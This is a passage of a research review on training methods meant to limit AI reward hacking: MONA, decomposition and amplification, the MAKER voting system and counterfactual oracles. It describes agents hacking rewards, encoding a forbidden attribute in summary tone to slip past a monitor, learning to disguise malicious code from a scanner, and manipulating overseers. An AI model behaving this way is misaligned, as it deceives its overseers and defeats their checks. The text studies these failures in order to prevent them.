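Farquhar and colleagues also take the result as evidence that approval can be useful without being very good, since the grader ignored test coverage. But the MONA agent may not have needed much foresight from the grader. Its tests were typically correct, if somewhat narrow, at the start of training, and MONA gave it no incentive to make them trivial. The experiment is good evidence that later rewards can corrupt an earlier step, but weaker evidence that an overseer can teach an agent to plan.

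The second experiment was about hidden reasoning. The agent read an invented loan application, wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A fixed model penalized summaries that alluded to nationality. The team built the data so that the sign of the applicant's cash flow (income minus expenses) predicted the correct label 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was

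$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$$

Over five runs of each method, the MONA agent reached roughly this score and the ordinary agent exceeded it. The monitor did not help distinguish them, since both received average penalties below 0.002 out of a maximum of 1.

To find out how the ordinary agent was doing it, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. The ordinary agent had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, one applicant was a teacher who earned \$61,468 a year and spent \$61,113. When she was listed as Welsh, which in this dataset meant the loan should be approved, the agent wrote a summary praising her very low debt-to-income ratio. When she was listed as English, it wrote a warning that she had very little disposable income.

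The team once accidentally ran this experiment with the monitor's reward reversed, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to hide information from its overseers, but not that pressure from a monitor taught it to.

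### Longer tasks on a grid

Both language experiments had only two steps. To study longer sequences, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a game in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a four-by-four grid. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent earns 1 point per box and can score with two if it first blocks the camera with one of them. The agent loses 0.01 points per move, but the game lasts at most 50 moves, so the point for a second box always outweighs the points lost on the extra moves.

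The overseer in this experiment was a table of numbers. To build it, the researchers computed how an ideal agent would play if it lost a point for a second box. The approval for each situation was that situation's value to the ideal agent. With this approval and a horizon of one step, the MONA agent put one box in the hole and stopped. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera.

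They then added random errors to the approval to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. The noisier the approval, the further ahead the agent had to look to play well. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a horizon long enough for strong play but too short for the hack. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it hacked less than it did with very noisy approval.

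The size of the safe range depended on how complicated the hack was. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, and its horizon could safely be longer when it needed more boxes. Outside a toy world, developers won't know how complicated the simplest hack is, so they would have to guess and leave a safety margin.

In a separate test, the team started with a neural network that always blocked the camera, and after training with MONA it stopped doing so. This is useful evidence that MONA changes which behavior is rewarded, because the network was already using the hack, whereas an agent that had never found it would have looked safe anyway.

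The grid experiment shows that short-horizon training can work over many steps when good approval is available. It can't show that people can supply such approval, because the researchers calculated it from the correct solution, and nobody has a correct solution for a lidar project.

A further experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at low prices, and MONA to keep them competing. The agents explored several ways to collude, including a coded opening bid of a hundredth of a cent, but under both methods they ended up bidding to their limits. The researchers blamed the complicated training setup. Because ordinary reinforcement learning did not lead to lasting collusion, the experiment could not show whether MONA would prevent it.

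### What an overseer may look at

The chief engineer's forecasts will often be wrong, and letting her see how things turn out might improve them. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loans. After the agent wrote a summary, a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and the result of that decision became the approval for the summary. Although the agent was trained for only one step ahead, it again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the fixed copy also responded to tone. The agent no longer had to cooperate with its own later self, since it could exploit the fixed copy's predictable responses.

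For this reason, they want approval to depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, and not on what happens afterward. They list six ways of producing it, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer predicts how she would finish the job herself and approves steps that would help her.
2. She predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. People can often judge a plan they couldn't have made, so this gives the agent more freedom. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases, and their main experiments use it.
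3. She asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market. Traders in a loan market might spot the coded nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the approval without telling her why.
4. She finishes the job herself, in a simulator or in reality, and bases her approval on the result. The agent can then gain by nudging her into completing a hack for it.
5. She lets the agent finish the job in a simulator. The agent has no incentive to exploit anything the simulator leaves out, but its other incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning.
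6. She lets the agent finish the job in the real world and works out the same credit that reinforcement learning would have given. This is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name.

A company with a six-month project will feel pressure to move down this list, because forecasting takes a lot of work and an engineer who has watched ten prototypes crack knows more than one who has to imagine it. She can use that experience when she judges the next project. The danger comes from letting the outcome of an agent's step decide the reward for that same step. In practice, outcomes may be hard to keep out of the rewards, since an overseer who learns from each batch of results and then rates similar steps is still letting some outcome information in, only more slowly.

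### Capability, cost and a small follow-up

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of early 2025. They thought people could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did catastrophic harm, so more monitoring was the better first response. They wanted MONA ready for systems whose reward hacking people could no longer detect.

The researchers give the example of an agent that learns to make money on a computer and discovers ransomware. A basic scanner catches the malicious code the agent sends out. If the developers then train the agent against the scanner using ordinary reinforcement learning, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gets no credit for compression unless compression looks useful to the overseer. The researchers compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic,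 which kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit inside one step. In the coding task, the agent could have written a program that recognized each test input and printed the expected answer. Developers have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and even a small step by a strongly superhuman agent might be too hard to judge.

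Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner, one of the MONA team, about whether this kind of training could produce AI that is smarter than humans. The team's paper says it could, but that the agent may perform worse because it won't learn excellent strategies that its overseer cannot understand. AlphaGo's Move 37, which baffled expert onlookers, would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way. The MONA experiments used a small language model and a toy grid, and their results don't rule out Byrnes's much larger estimate of the performance loss for far more capable systems.

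In the grid experiments, the approval came from a calculation, but a practical system would need to learn it from examples. Heath (2026), an independent researcher, made a first attempt at this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether an action belonged to the intended behavior and the other whether it belonged to the hack, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval.

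| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA, calculated approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and hacks | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Behaves as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The first two columns come from data the DeepMind team released. Heath checked the contrast in those files but did not retrain the agents, so these figures are not an independent replication. The last column is new and comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work.

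The learned overseer's agent never hacked, but it also rarely accomplished anything. Its true return was −0.363, not far from the −0.50 for using all 50 moves without scoring. Heath calls the safety result weak because an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. More training might have made the agent competent, or might have brought the hack back. Heath sees the next problem as learning approval with enough foresight to be useful, but the experiment is too small to show how hard that is.

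### Ngo's objections and the replies

In his 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*, Richard Ngo argued that methods of this kind would either fail to compete or lose their safety advantage. Rohin Shah, who later became MONA's senior author, replied at length, and the two narrowed their disagreement considerably.

Ngo's first objection was that approval makes more work for the supervisor. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a supervisor can wait to see whether a step worked, and the agent works out which earlier actions deserve the credit. With approval, the supervisor must assign that credit before the outcome is known. If the agent emails a supplier, the engineer has to decide right away whether it was a good email. Under ordinary training, she could give it 0, then reward or penalize the agent when the supplier replied.

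Shah answered that somebody has to predict long-term effects, since nobody can wait a hundred years to score one action. If people don't trust the agent to choose according to what they think is good, they have to make the prediction themselves, perhaps with the agent's help. This argument is persuasive for very distant effects, but less so for the supplier example, where the evidence arrives within a few days and a competitor will use it.

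Shah also suggested that the supervisor could record a whole sequence of actions, see how it ended and only then rate each action separately. Ngo replied that this would bring back the original danger. If ten actions together fooled the supervisor into thinking the project had gone wonderfully, she would approve all ten, and the agent would learn the whole scheme. The supervisor would be assigning credit as reinforcement learning does. Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over a given number of actions shouldn't let the agent take that many before judging them. The later loan experiment supports Ngo's argument, since the hack returned once approval depended on outcomes. MONA's rules forbid the arrangement Shah had suggested.

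Ngo then argued that approval and reward are not as different as they look. If $M(s,a)$ is a perfect approval score for action $a$ in situation $s$, then a reward of

$$R(s,a)=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

would teach a far-sighted agent the same behavior, where $s'$ is the next situation. When the agent adds the value of the next situation to this reward, the subtracted term cancels and $M(s,a)$ is left. So anyone who could write perfect approval could also write a perfect reward. Shah accepted this but saw no reason to do it. The approval has already worked out how much credit each action deserves, and the conversion throws that information away and makes the agent recover it.

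Shah's main argument was that a small mistake in a reward could encourage a catastrophe, while a small mistake in approval probably would not. His example was the well-known case of an AI in a boat-racing game that learned to collect points by going around in circles. The designers had rewarded points without foreseeing this, but a person asked to approve each turn of the boat would have objected.

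Ngo answered with the example of a berry-picking agent whose supervisor approves of an action to the extent that she expects it to yield more berries. Gaining power and resources would help the agent collect berries, so a supervisor who predicted correctly would approve of those actions too. Shah replied that the supervisor would disapprove when she saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo said that she could notice this just as well under ordinary training if she were watching. He agreed that approval might force supervisors to watch, but doubted that anyone would give up so much for that benefit.

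Another commenter thought a dangerous plan was unlikely to go ahead because it would need many separate approvals. Ngo replied that the approvals aren't independent, because the supervisor asks the same question about every step. If she can be wrong about what leads to more berries, she can be wrong in the same direction a hundred times, so checking more steps helps only to the extent that her errors differ.

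Like Byrnes, both men thought that short-horizon training need not produce a short-sighted agent. Farquhar and colleagues accept a version of this. MONA removes one incentive to hack, but dispositions acquired elsewhere in training may still lead a model to pursue hacks that MONA does not reward.

Ngo and Shah ended up disagreeing about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Ngo thought a competitive system would have to invent new strategies. He argued that to approve one, a supervisor must predict where it leads and decide how good that would be, and that she would then do better to look at the actual outcome. Shah thought people mostly judge by habits and rules of thumb. Most people reject killing one patient to save five others with his organs, and he doubted that they decide this by adding up outcomes. Similarly, a good engineer can reject a test with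 no control group before knowing how it would turn out.

Such standards will keep an agent from doing bad work, but they won't always pick out the one research direction in twenty that leads to a cheaper sensor. Shah's answer was an overseer more capable than the agent. This overseer, perhaps a person with many AI assistants, might be slow and expensive, while the agent learned to act quickly on the overseer's judgments. The agent could then come up with plans no unaided human would have found, as long as the overseer could have found them. Shah agreed that an overseer less intelligent than the agent would probably have to judge by consequences. His defense of approval therefore needs an overseer who stays ahead as the agent improves, and a chief engineer working alone is unlikely to do so for long.

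## The case for splitting long tasks into short ones

A chief engineer could judge a capable agent's work if she had enough help. She may be unable to judge a complete lidar design, but she can ask one assistant to check the optics and another to check how the housing sheds heat, then judge whether their answers fit together. This approach is called *decomposition*. Its defenders think a system could do six months of good work this way even if no part of it ever planned more than a day ahead.

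### Amplification and distillation

Christiano's plan for strengthening the overseer and the agent together, *iterated amplification and distillation*, works by decomposition. Hubinger counted it among the major contenders for building safe advanced AI. It starts with a human, $H$, and a simple AI, $A_0$. In the amplification step, $H$ takes on a hard question with many copies of $A_0$ to help her. She splits the question up, hands out the parts and combines the answers. Together they can answer harder questions than either could alone, but they are slow. In the distillation step, developers train a new AI, $A_1$, to do quickly what the whole group did slowly. $H$ then works with copies of $A_1$, and the cycle repeats. A critique titled *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* puts the algorithm in one line:

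$$A_{n+1} = \text{Distil}(\text{Amplify}(H, A_n))$$

Suppose $H$ always splits a question into ten parts, and distillation loses nothing. One call to $A_1$ then replaces one piece of human work and 10 calls to $A_0$. One call to $A_2$ replaces 11 pieces of human work and 100 calls to $A_0$, and one call to $A_3$ replaces 111 pieces and 1,000 calls. $H$'s longest task is still to divide one question and combine ten answers, but the amount of thought behind each answer grows about tenfold per round.

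Developers can distill by imitation, training $A_{n+1}$ to copy the group's answers, or by approval, training it on the group's ratings of answers it proposes. Distilling by approval makes $A_{n+1}$ an approval-directed agent whose overseer is $H$ plus all her assistants. With either method, the AI in training should be only slightly more capable than the AI already helping to oversee it.

The method assumes that hard questions can be divided into parts that someone can answer without seeing the whole, and that distillation preserves both the quality of the answers and the good intentions behind them. Most objections are to one of these assumptions.

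### Work whose results arrive late

Stuhlmüller and Byun have a more commercial reason to want decomposition. Developers can't reward an AI for outcomes until they happen, and for some of the most valuable work that takes decades or never happens. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* gives the examples of predicting the long-term effects of vaccines, making AI policy and doing alignment research. A developer can easily collect data on what happens 30 minutes after an action, but not 30 years after. If people can split a long task into short pieces that each make sense alone, they can train an AI on human demonstrations and ratings of the pieces, without waiting for the final outcome.

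Stuhlmüller and Byun call this reduction *factored cognition*. Their organization, Ought, had earlier tested it with people who each saw only a small part of a problem. Their example for AI is a literature review by someone who wonders whether to take iron supplements. She makes the question precise, then searches for papers. For each paper, she asks whether it studied people like her, whether it was a randomized trial, and whether its risk of bias is tolerable. She discards the papers that fail and combines the rest. If none are left, she loosens the question and searches again. Another person could check any of these steps without waiting to see whether the iron helped.

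They also point out that people already trust some work because of how others did it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well. The telescope is a good example of long-horizon work that nobody could rehearse in full, but engineers presumably understood the modules partly because they had tested similar ones, so their confidence depended on outcomes as well as process.

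On the lidar project, a competitor's advantage would depend on how soon the results can be measured. The team can measure a prototype's range in an afternoon, so a competitor can train an agent on that measurement. But neither of them can train on how the sensor will hold up over fifteen winters, or on whether regulators will still allow its laser, because nobody can measure those outcomes this year.

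Eric Drexler's model of *comprehensive AI services* falls between the two kinds of training. Drexler pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services with bounded jobs rather than a single agent. One service might simulate optics, another might negotiate with suppliers, and a company would combine them as needed. Stuhlmüller and Byun describe the services as having clearly defined roles on a larger scale, while developers train each one on outcomes. A lidar company could therefore use outcome rewards to make an excellent optics simulator without rewarding any system for how the whole project turns out. Somebody still has to decide which services to call and in what order, and if the company gives that job to an AI trained on the project's success, it has an unrestricted agent directing the services.

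Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that the history of machine learning is evidence against their approach. Early vision and language systems had structured parts, but systems trained end to end on final results did much better and replaced them. Even a developer who starts with sensible parts can nearly always improve a given score by adjusting all of them together, after which no part has a meaning of its own. Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that an advanced process-based system would resist this, because part of it would evaluate proposed changes and reject any that made a component's role less clear.

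A reader of Ought's post asked why the people maintaining the system would install such a rule when they were under pressure to raise the score. He thought modular systems could win on cost instead. A company that builds robot arms can buy a general vision network and a general movement network and connect them, sharing the cost of training each one with many other customers. Someone else replied that maintainers also have a selfish reason to care about process, since a system tuned only to a final score may fail when conditions change. These arguments show only that some buyers may prefer modular systems, not that the systems will perform as well.

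### Errors that add up

Splitting a task creates more places for it to fail. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, and one failure ruins everything. The chance of finishing is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about 0.004 percent. But short steps also make errors cheap to correct, because several workers can do the same step separately and vote. If $p$ is the chance that one worker gets a step right, a majority of three gets it right with probability

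$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.99$ this is about 0.9997, and the chance of finishing all 1,000 steps rises to 74 percent. With five workers, that chance rises to 99 percent.

| Votes per step | Wrong majorities | Finishes 1,000 steps | Finishes 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.004% | almost never |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 74% | almost never |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 99.97% | 71% |
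| 9 | 1 in 82 million | over 99.99% | 99% |

If the workers make their mistakes independently, a project a thousand times longer needs only four more votes per step to be equally reliable. This is the best quantitative argument for splitting long tasks into short ones.

Copies of one language model learned from the same text, so they will often misunderstand the same things. Suppose that in one step out of 1,000, on average, all the copies share a false belief, such as that a certain glue survives hard frost. They will vote for the glue unanimously, and the engineer may take their agreement as evidence that it will work. Even if voting fixes every other error, the chance of finishing 1,000 steps can't exceed $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent, however many copies vote. When most voters share a mistake, voting makes things worse. If each of five workers has a 60 percent chance of choosing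 the same wrong answer, the majority will choose it 68 percent of the time.

The arithmetic overstates the risk of failure in one respect, because few real projects fail from a single error. If the glue fails in a freezing test, the team picks another glue and loses a month. Good tests between steps can therefore replace some of the voting, and they also catch mistakes that every voter shares.

### A million moves without a mistake

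Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this kind of error correction with real language models. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575. In earlier tests by other researchers, leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

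MAKER uses a separate language model call for each move. The call receives the rules, the current position, the previous move and a recipe for choosing the next one. Under the recipe, the model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve that disk. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. The model returns its move and the new position, which MAKER passes on to the next call.

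For each step, MAKER keeps collecting answers until one of them is ahead of every other by $k$ votes. In the worst case, where all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, the chance of completing $s$ steps is

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

At an error rate of one in 1,000, a lead of two votes would give about a 35 percent chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, and a lead of three would give 99.9 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

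This works only if the steps are tiny. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time would get all 1,000 moves in a block right about once in 23,000 tries, so models voting on whole blocks would hardly ever agree on the correct sequence. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed for reliable voting grows exponentially with the number of moves per block.

The team ran the puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and required a lead of three votes. MAKER also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), because long answers usually came from confused reasoning. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

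However, the mistakes were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole run. Both were wrong on many more steps when long answers were allowed and a program tried to repair bad formatting. Discarding the suspicious answers reduced the number of these steps.

Step 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model read one peg in the wrong direction, mistook the bottom disk for the top one, and put disk 13 where it couldn't legally go. Two wrong answers made the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position differently, so MAKER counted them as separate answers, which split the vote for that mistake. The correct answer won, and its lead kept growing when the team drew extra samples.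 Even so, this was a simple puzzle with the instructions in the prompt, and many copies of the model still made the same mistake on one step in a million.

### What a puzzle with a known recipe can show

MAKER is strong evidence that a system can complete a long task without any one part handling more than a short stretch of it. No call to the model required the information that there were a million moves, and none could have produced a plan ten moves long. The result also counters the common objection that small errors by language models must eventually ruin any long chain of steps.

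But the researchers put the recipe, which contained all the planning, in the prompt to separate *execution*, which is carrying out a plan, from *insight*, which is coming up with one. A lidar project has no such recipe. Its team can't tell in advance how many steps there will be, and whether a step was right may depend on what a supplier does in the autumn. Voting also needs answers that match, as they can when the question is where to move disk 13. If a thousand calls each produced a sensible research proposal, the proposals might all be different.

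In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the system find the steps itself for multiplying two large numbers, which language models do badly in a single attempt. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results. Other agents voted on the proposals, solved the smallest pieces, and voted on the combined answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with two six-digit numbers.

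This is closer to research, since nobody supplied the decomposition. But children learn at school how to split up a multiplication, and the method must appear in the model's training data thousands of times. The experiment shows that a model can retrieve a known way of dividing a problem and carry it out reliably. Nobody yet knows how to divide the problem of designing a radically cheaper sensor. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be decomposed, or have a decomposition that would take too much computing to find.

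MAKER also had an unusual advantage. The researchers knew the correct answer at every step, so they could measure the error rate on a random sample and choose the number of votes before paying for the full run. A research team rarely knows the correct answers in advance, and without them it can't easily tell whether 1 percent or 20 percent of its steps are wrong.

### Yudkowsky's challenges

Yudkowsky made the most detailed attack on amplification in a 2018 critique, which MIRI, his institute, published with Christiano's replies inserted. He called the amplified system a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but follows written instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. The room as a whole answers questions in Chinese, but the man doesn't know what it is saying. Similarly, Yudkowsky imagined a huge number of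 well-meaning people who each work for one day and pass messages along, with no one understanding the whole. If the system worked out something that none of them could follow, their good intentions would not guide it.

The one-day limit came from Christiano's own plan, as Yudkowsky understood it. Developers would train the AI on examples of people working, and they couldn't collect enough examples if each one took a month.

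Each worker in such a system starts the day knowing arithmetic and can understand algebra by evening. Yudkowsky asked how these workers would invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that uses fairly advanced calculus. He chose this example because he could think of no everyday metaphor that would let a worker without calculus use the idea. The only way he saw for them to invent it was to carry out, step by step, a larger program they did not understand. That program might have goals of its own, and it might learn to manipulate the workers into approving of it.

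Christiano answered that his plan was to build weak agents that don't pursue harmful goals, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding such goals, and repeat. He did not assume that a system of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning, and he agreed that if the combination did add harmful goals, they would be "back to square one". He thought that he and Yudkowsky really disagreed about how far thinking can be broken into parts, and proposed to settle this by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results. He also thought that people would eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each had little time.

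MAKER looks a lot like the bureaucracy in Yudkowsky's example. Its workers follow a rule without seeing the whole task, and together they do something none could do alone. This is harmless because the people who wrote the rule understood it. Yudkowsky's challenge was to explain where the rule comes from when no worker could invent it, and solving a puzzle with the rule in the prompt doesn't show that.

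The models available to do the short tasks have improved more than the argument for splitting has. By METR's measurements, the best models can often finish day-long tasks, and they can already do calculus. A system made of such workers starts far ahead of one made of people learning algebra. It would still have difficulty with ideas that are as far beyond today's models as calculus is beyond arithmetic.

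Yudkowsky's other main challenge concerned distillation. The plan interested him mainly because an exact imitation of a good person would be as good as that person. With ordinary training, developers can check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it's much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory chips to send radio signals. An exact copy of an honest programmer would not add such signals.

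However, imitating a person's work exactly is harder than doing the work. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats a great Go player than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from that player's. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could copy a person exactly would already be a superintelligence, so developers would first need a safe way to build one. He expected a rougher copy to lose much of the protection.

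Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he had never relied on it. He would use a smarter overseer with some view into the agent's thinking to spot harmful side effects, plus separate methods for finding situations in which the agent might behave badly. He called both problems hard and wrote that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. This makes the plan more realistic but also more work to build. Yudkowsky guessed that building AI safely would plausibly add two years of development in total, which is longer than many companies' lead over their rivals.

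### Wentworth's doubts about dividing problems

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, accepts that some problems divide well, as assembly lines and competitive markets in interchangeable parts show, but he doubts that problems do in general. A group of 100 can always match one person's month of work by letting one member do the job alone, so the fair test is whether the group can succeed when each member does only a small, simple piece. Amplification has to divide every problem and then each of its parts, so a single part that people can't divide may be enough to stop the project.

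His evidence comes from human organizations, where most people see only a small part of the work and coordination is hard. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, replied that organizations struggle mainly because their members want different things. Economists attribute many of the inefficiencies of firms and markets to these conflicting aims. Copies of one well-meaning person would share aims, and there could be as many copies as the work required.

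Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal but still had plenty of coordination problems. He thinks much of the difficulty is a lack of information. Even people who trust each other completely may not know how much a request will burden someone else, or which of many contributions made a project succeed. A commenter gave a supporting example from the Covid pandemic. People in the commenter's shared house trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They ended most of the negotiation by charging each person a dollar for every one-in-a-million risk of infection they took on.

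The house example supports Wentworth's diagnosis but also shows that the problem can have an easy fix. Another commenter suggested that an AI system could devote 90 or 99 percent of its labor to coordination, which no human firm could afford. Wentworth thought designing the coordination would be about as hard as the problem the system was meant to solve.

He also worries about which messages reach the top of a very large tree of workers. A worker far down may ignore the assigned question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, workers at each level pass it upward, whether or not it is true. With enough workers generating messages, the ones that reach the top could be extremely persuasive even if nobody meant to deceive. Every level has the same weaknesses, so the problem resembles the shared mistake in the voting arithmetic,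 though less exactly. One commenter suggested attaching the tree to a laboratory, so that experiments could test many of the intermediate answers. That would help the lidar team a great deal, because a test could show that a glue cracks however persuasive the argument for it was. It would help much less with questions of long-term strategy, which are the kind Stuhlmüller and Byun most wanted decomposition for.

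A part of a task that can't be divided is a less serious problem for a company than for someone who wants a complete solution to alignment. The company can give that part to one capable person, or to one AI with a lot of context, and split up the rest. But as the undivided parts get larger, the overseer has to judge more at once, and splitting the task adds less safety.

### Learning that takes months

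Some work may be hard to split because the worker has to change along the way. An engineer who spends years on optics gains new ways of thinking as well as facts. Byrnes treats this as a reason to expect amplification to fall short of the most powerful AI. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that "real" continual learning permanently changes a system's *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside its network, so that new ideas can build on earlier new ideas. A language model in use normally has fixed weights, and what it picks up during a job exists only as text in its input.

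Byrnes imagines training a model to imitate a game-playing AI as that AI learns an Atari game from scratch over a million rounds, then freezing the model's weights. To keep improving as the original did, the model would have to reproduce the original's entire learning process inside a fixed network, which Byrnes considers practically impossible. He thinks language models can likewise imitate a person before or after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between. If Byrnes is right, a distilled model that imitates people would have the results of their past learning without their ability to learn. A million copies of it could exchange notes for a year and still lack a new concept that one person working alone would have reached.

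In one of his illustrations, Grog, a man from 30,000 BC, has to invent a cheaper lidar sensor using a database drawn from 1,000 textbooks. Grog looks up a rule about pulsed lasers but does not know what a laser is. He would need years of study before the database was useful to him.

A commenter replied that language models can write notes to themselves, and that training on longer tasks could teach them to write better ones. A model might work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to its own way of reading, and build on it later. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain such explanations. The model reads its notes with the same fixed weights each time it produces a word, and he didn't think any text could convey a whole new field in the limited processing available for one word. He proposed training a model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it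 the textbooks to see whether it could extend the subject. He predicted that it would fail, but noted that nobody had tried. The commenter agreed that the models of the time would fail, but disagreed about future ones.

The commenter's other reply is more useful for judging whether bounded designs can compete. The commenter argues that much valuable work, possibly including most AI research, may need few new concepts because the existing fields are already well developed. Byrnes made a similar point about coding when another reader objected that his argument would once have ruled out AI doing eight-hour programming tasks. He answered that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do those tasks without learning anything new. If so, a system of short steps could take on many long projects before it reached the limit Byrnes describes, and building a lidar sensor from known components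 might well be one of them.

The limit also applies to an unrestricted agent built on the same frozen model. It puts bounded designs at a disadvantage only if rivals build agents that keep learning from their own results. Amplification does change the weights, once per round, when developers distill the group's work into the next model. Byrnes doubts that a closed system of language models could develop useful new concepts and add them to its own weights through distillation. A reader thought that a recently published AI system for mathematics suggested otherwise. Byrnes pointed out that this system relied on proof-checking software to verify its work, but he left the question open.

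A lidar company keeps getting new information, because its engineers learn from prototypes that break. The engineers could form the new concepts themselves and pass them to the AI at the next round of distillation. The project would then advance only as fast as the engineers learn, while a rival whose agent could learn by itself would not have to wait for its engineers.

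## The case for oracles that only answer questions

If the lidar engineers have to do much of the learning themselves, perhaps they could run the whole project and use AI only to answer questions. Defenders of oracles think this would provide much of the benefit of an AI that takes steps in the project itself, because one good answer, such as which laser will be cheap in two years, can save months of work. It is hard, though, to reward an oracle for useful answers without giving it a reason to manipulate the people who read them.

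### Scoring the answers that nobody reads

Suppose the engineers ask what a supplier will charge for a laser in six months, and the oracle earns a reward if its prediction comes true. If it answers \$40 and the supplier hears the prediction, the supplier may well charge \$40. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, an oracle with a lot of freedom in how it phrases its answers may choose wording that makes them come true.

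Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle to have no such incentive. Most of the time, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then shows people the answer. Occasionally, at random, it hides the answer from everyone, which is called an *erasure*. An automated scorer then waits for the true value to appear and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rule is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

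Here $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the true value, and $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning the oracle gets the best expected score by reporting what it really expects. One such rule is $-(F-o)^2$. If the laser is equally likely to cost \$30 or \$50, an answer of 40 scores −100 on average and an answer of 50 scores −200.

The oracle doesn't know whether its answer will be erased before anyone reads it. Its answer affects its reward only if erased, so its best answer is $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ given erasure $E$. A message that persuaded the engineers to release the oracle wouldn't increase its reward, provided the oracle can't manipulate the automated scorer.

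Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the rule on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people saw it, a company earned 70 percent of that figure plus 60 percent of whatever the network had predicted. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased before anyone saw them, but not when people read them. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw the prediction, the trained network predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to $0.7\times 6+0.6\times 6=7.8$. A network rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do best by predicting 10.5, since $0.7\times 6+0.6\times 10.5=10.5$. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate when people read its predictions, but it gains nothing by influencing what happens after they do.

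### What the erasures cost

If the lidar team asks 10,000 questions and the system erases 1 percent of the answers, only those 100 train the oracle. If the correct answer takes six months to appear, so does each score. Erasing 10 percent would produce 1,000 scores, but the team would lose 1,000 answers. Developers could first train the oracle on past events and use the 100 scores only to correct it, but past events will be a poor guide to a new kind of sensor.

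The engineers can't replace an erased answer by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might foresee that they would, and its answer would then describe a world in which the engineers got an oracle's advice.

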